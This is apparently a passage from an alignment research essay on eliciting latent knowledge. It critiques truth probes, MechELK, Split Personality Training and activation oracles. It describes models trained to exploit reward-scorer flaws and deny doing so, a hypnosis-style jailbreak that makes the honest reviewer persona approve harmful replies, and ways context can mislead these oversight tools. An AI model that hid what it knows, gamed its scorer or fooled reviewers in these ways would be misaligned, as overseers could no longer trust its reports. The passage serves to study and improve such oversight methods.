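where h is the activation and the weights w and b are fixed. The activation depends on the context but the weights don't, so the method works only if the same direction separates true from false claims in every context where people use it.

If a new context rotates the truth direction, the information may still be there, but a probe needs different weights to recover it. Fitting those weights requires claims with known truth values in the new context, which people may not have. If the context instead changes which claims the model encodes as true, the fixed probe will assign high confidence to whatever the context supports. The probe would then resemble the reporter that simulates a human in eliciting latent knowledge.

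Users might try to check the readout by adding questions with known answers to the same context. After the chakras conversation that Lampinen and colleagues used, control questions about science would have given false assurance, because the probe still worked on those. Control questions would have to be close to the disputed subject, where reliable answers may be hardest to get.

Another option is to remove the context and read the claim on its own. That works for a fact the model learned in training, such as the capital of France, but not for the diamond in the ELK scenario, because the AI knows about the theft only from observations in its context. A readout for ELK therefore has to keep what the model has learned from the context while ignoring what the context merely asserts. Probes on quirky models suggest this may be possible, at least when the false answer is triggered by a name rather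 than an argument.

### MechELK needs the answer it is meant to find

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, combine several methods for finding and using hidden knowledge. In the first stage, they run the model on a question followed by each candidate answer and look for features, taken from a sparse autoencoder, that are more active with the correct answer than with the wrong ones. In the second, they keep the features that make the correct answer more probable when they strengthen them. In the third, they add a weighted sum of those features to the model's activations:

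h′ = h + λv*, with v* = Σ cᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ measures how much that feature raises the probability of the correct answer, and λ sets the strength of the push.

The first two stages both use the correct answer to the question, which a user facing a real ELK problem doesn't have. The method also chooses its directions because they favour the correct answer, so the model giving that answer more often doesn't show that it knew the answer beforehand. An obvious control is to run the method with a wrong answer labelled as correct. If the method "elicits" the wrong answer about as often, it is mainly steering the model.

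Park and colleagues report an average accuracy of 84.7%, although the six results in their main table average 83.4%. The tests cover common misconceptions, quirky models, and scenarios meant to resemble deceptive AI. None of the tests puts a false claim in the prompt to see whether the method recovers the fact the model has stored. We would learn little from such a test as long as the method starts from the known answer.

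### Split Personality Training

Another approach is to train the model to report on itself. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) add a small set of weights that stays off while the model answers. They then switch it on, and an "honest persona" reviews the answer and passes or fails it.

They tested this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to exploit invented flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to deny doing so. The model never admitted this without the honest persona. With it, the best version caught 96.6% of the affected replies and passed 95.3% of the clean ones. An ordinary Llama model that reviewed the same replies caught 46.1%. The honest persona often named the invented flaws, which an outside reader could not have known, so it must have had access to something the model learned in training.

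It is less clear how much the reviews depend on what the model represented while it wrote the reply. In the best version, the added weights are active when the persona reads the conversation, so they change the activations for the original reply. When Dietz and colleagues left those activations unchanged, overall accuracy fell from 96.0% to between 84.8% and 87.3%.

They also estimated how much the model's own reasoning contributed in a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B. One reviewer learned from Gemma's replies and another from replies by Qwen, whose reasoning Gemma could not have accessed. Attaching the wrong system prompts to the replies lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points for the first reviewer and 4.5 for the second. The 4.7-point difference is a rough estimate of how much the first reviewer used Gemma's own reasoning, with the rest of the loss coming from cues in the text.

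These experiments used models trained to deny what they know. They didn't test what happens when the context contradicts a fact stored in the weights, and there are reasons to think the honest persona would struggle with that. It reads the same context as the main model, so a persuasive false document could mislead both. Role-play can also affect it. An automated attacker, often using a hypnosis scenario, got the persona to approve harmful replies after about four attempts on average, although adding one sentence made the Qwen version withstand 50 attempts.

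The persona was also poor at detecting fabricated statistics unless its training included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a number without representing it as false. A document could also lead the model to represent a false claim as true, in which case even an honest report would repeat the claim.

### Decoders that describe activations in words

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. It is usually a finetuned copy of the model it examines. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes oracles, trained on about a million examples, for four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. The researchers apply each oracle to the original model and, without training the oracle further, to finetuned versions of that model.

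Activation oracles are attractive for ELK because a user could ask one whether the model represents a claim as true, or whether it doubts the context, without training a probe for each question. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text. In the Paris sentence, it could recover "The following statement is incorrect" and report that the model represents the claim as false. It could also recover "Paris is the capital of France" and confirm the claim from its own knowledge of geography. Neither answer would be evidence about what the examined model represents.

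An oracle can also fail to report something that an activation contains. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between whether an activation contains a concept and whether the oracle can put it into words, so an activation may contain doubt that the oracle's answer doesn't mention. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. None of these results shows what an oracle reports when the context contradicts a stored fact.

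A useful test would examine a model whose knowledge differs from the oracle's. Researchers could use SDF to teach a model that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, leave the oracle with the usual 350°F, and give the model a prompt that mentions cakes but no temperature. If the oracle reported 450°F, the figure could not have come from the text or the oracle's own knowledge. The researchers could then add a sentence that calls 450°F incorrect and see whether the report changes. A second copy of the oracle, given only the text, would show how much of any change came from reading that sentence.
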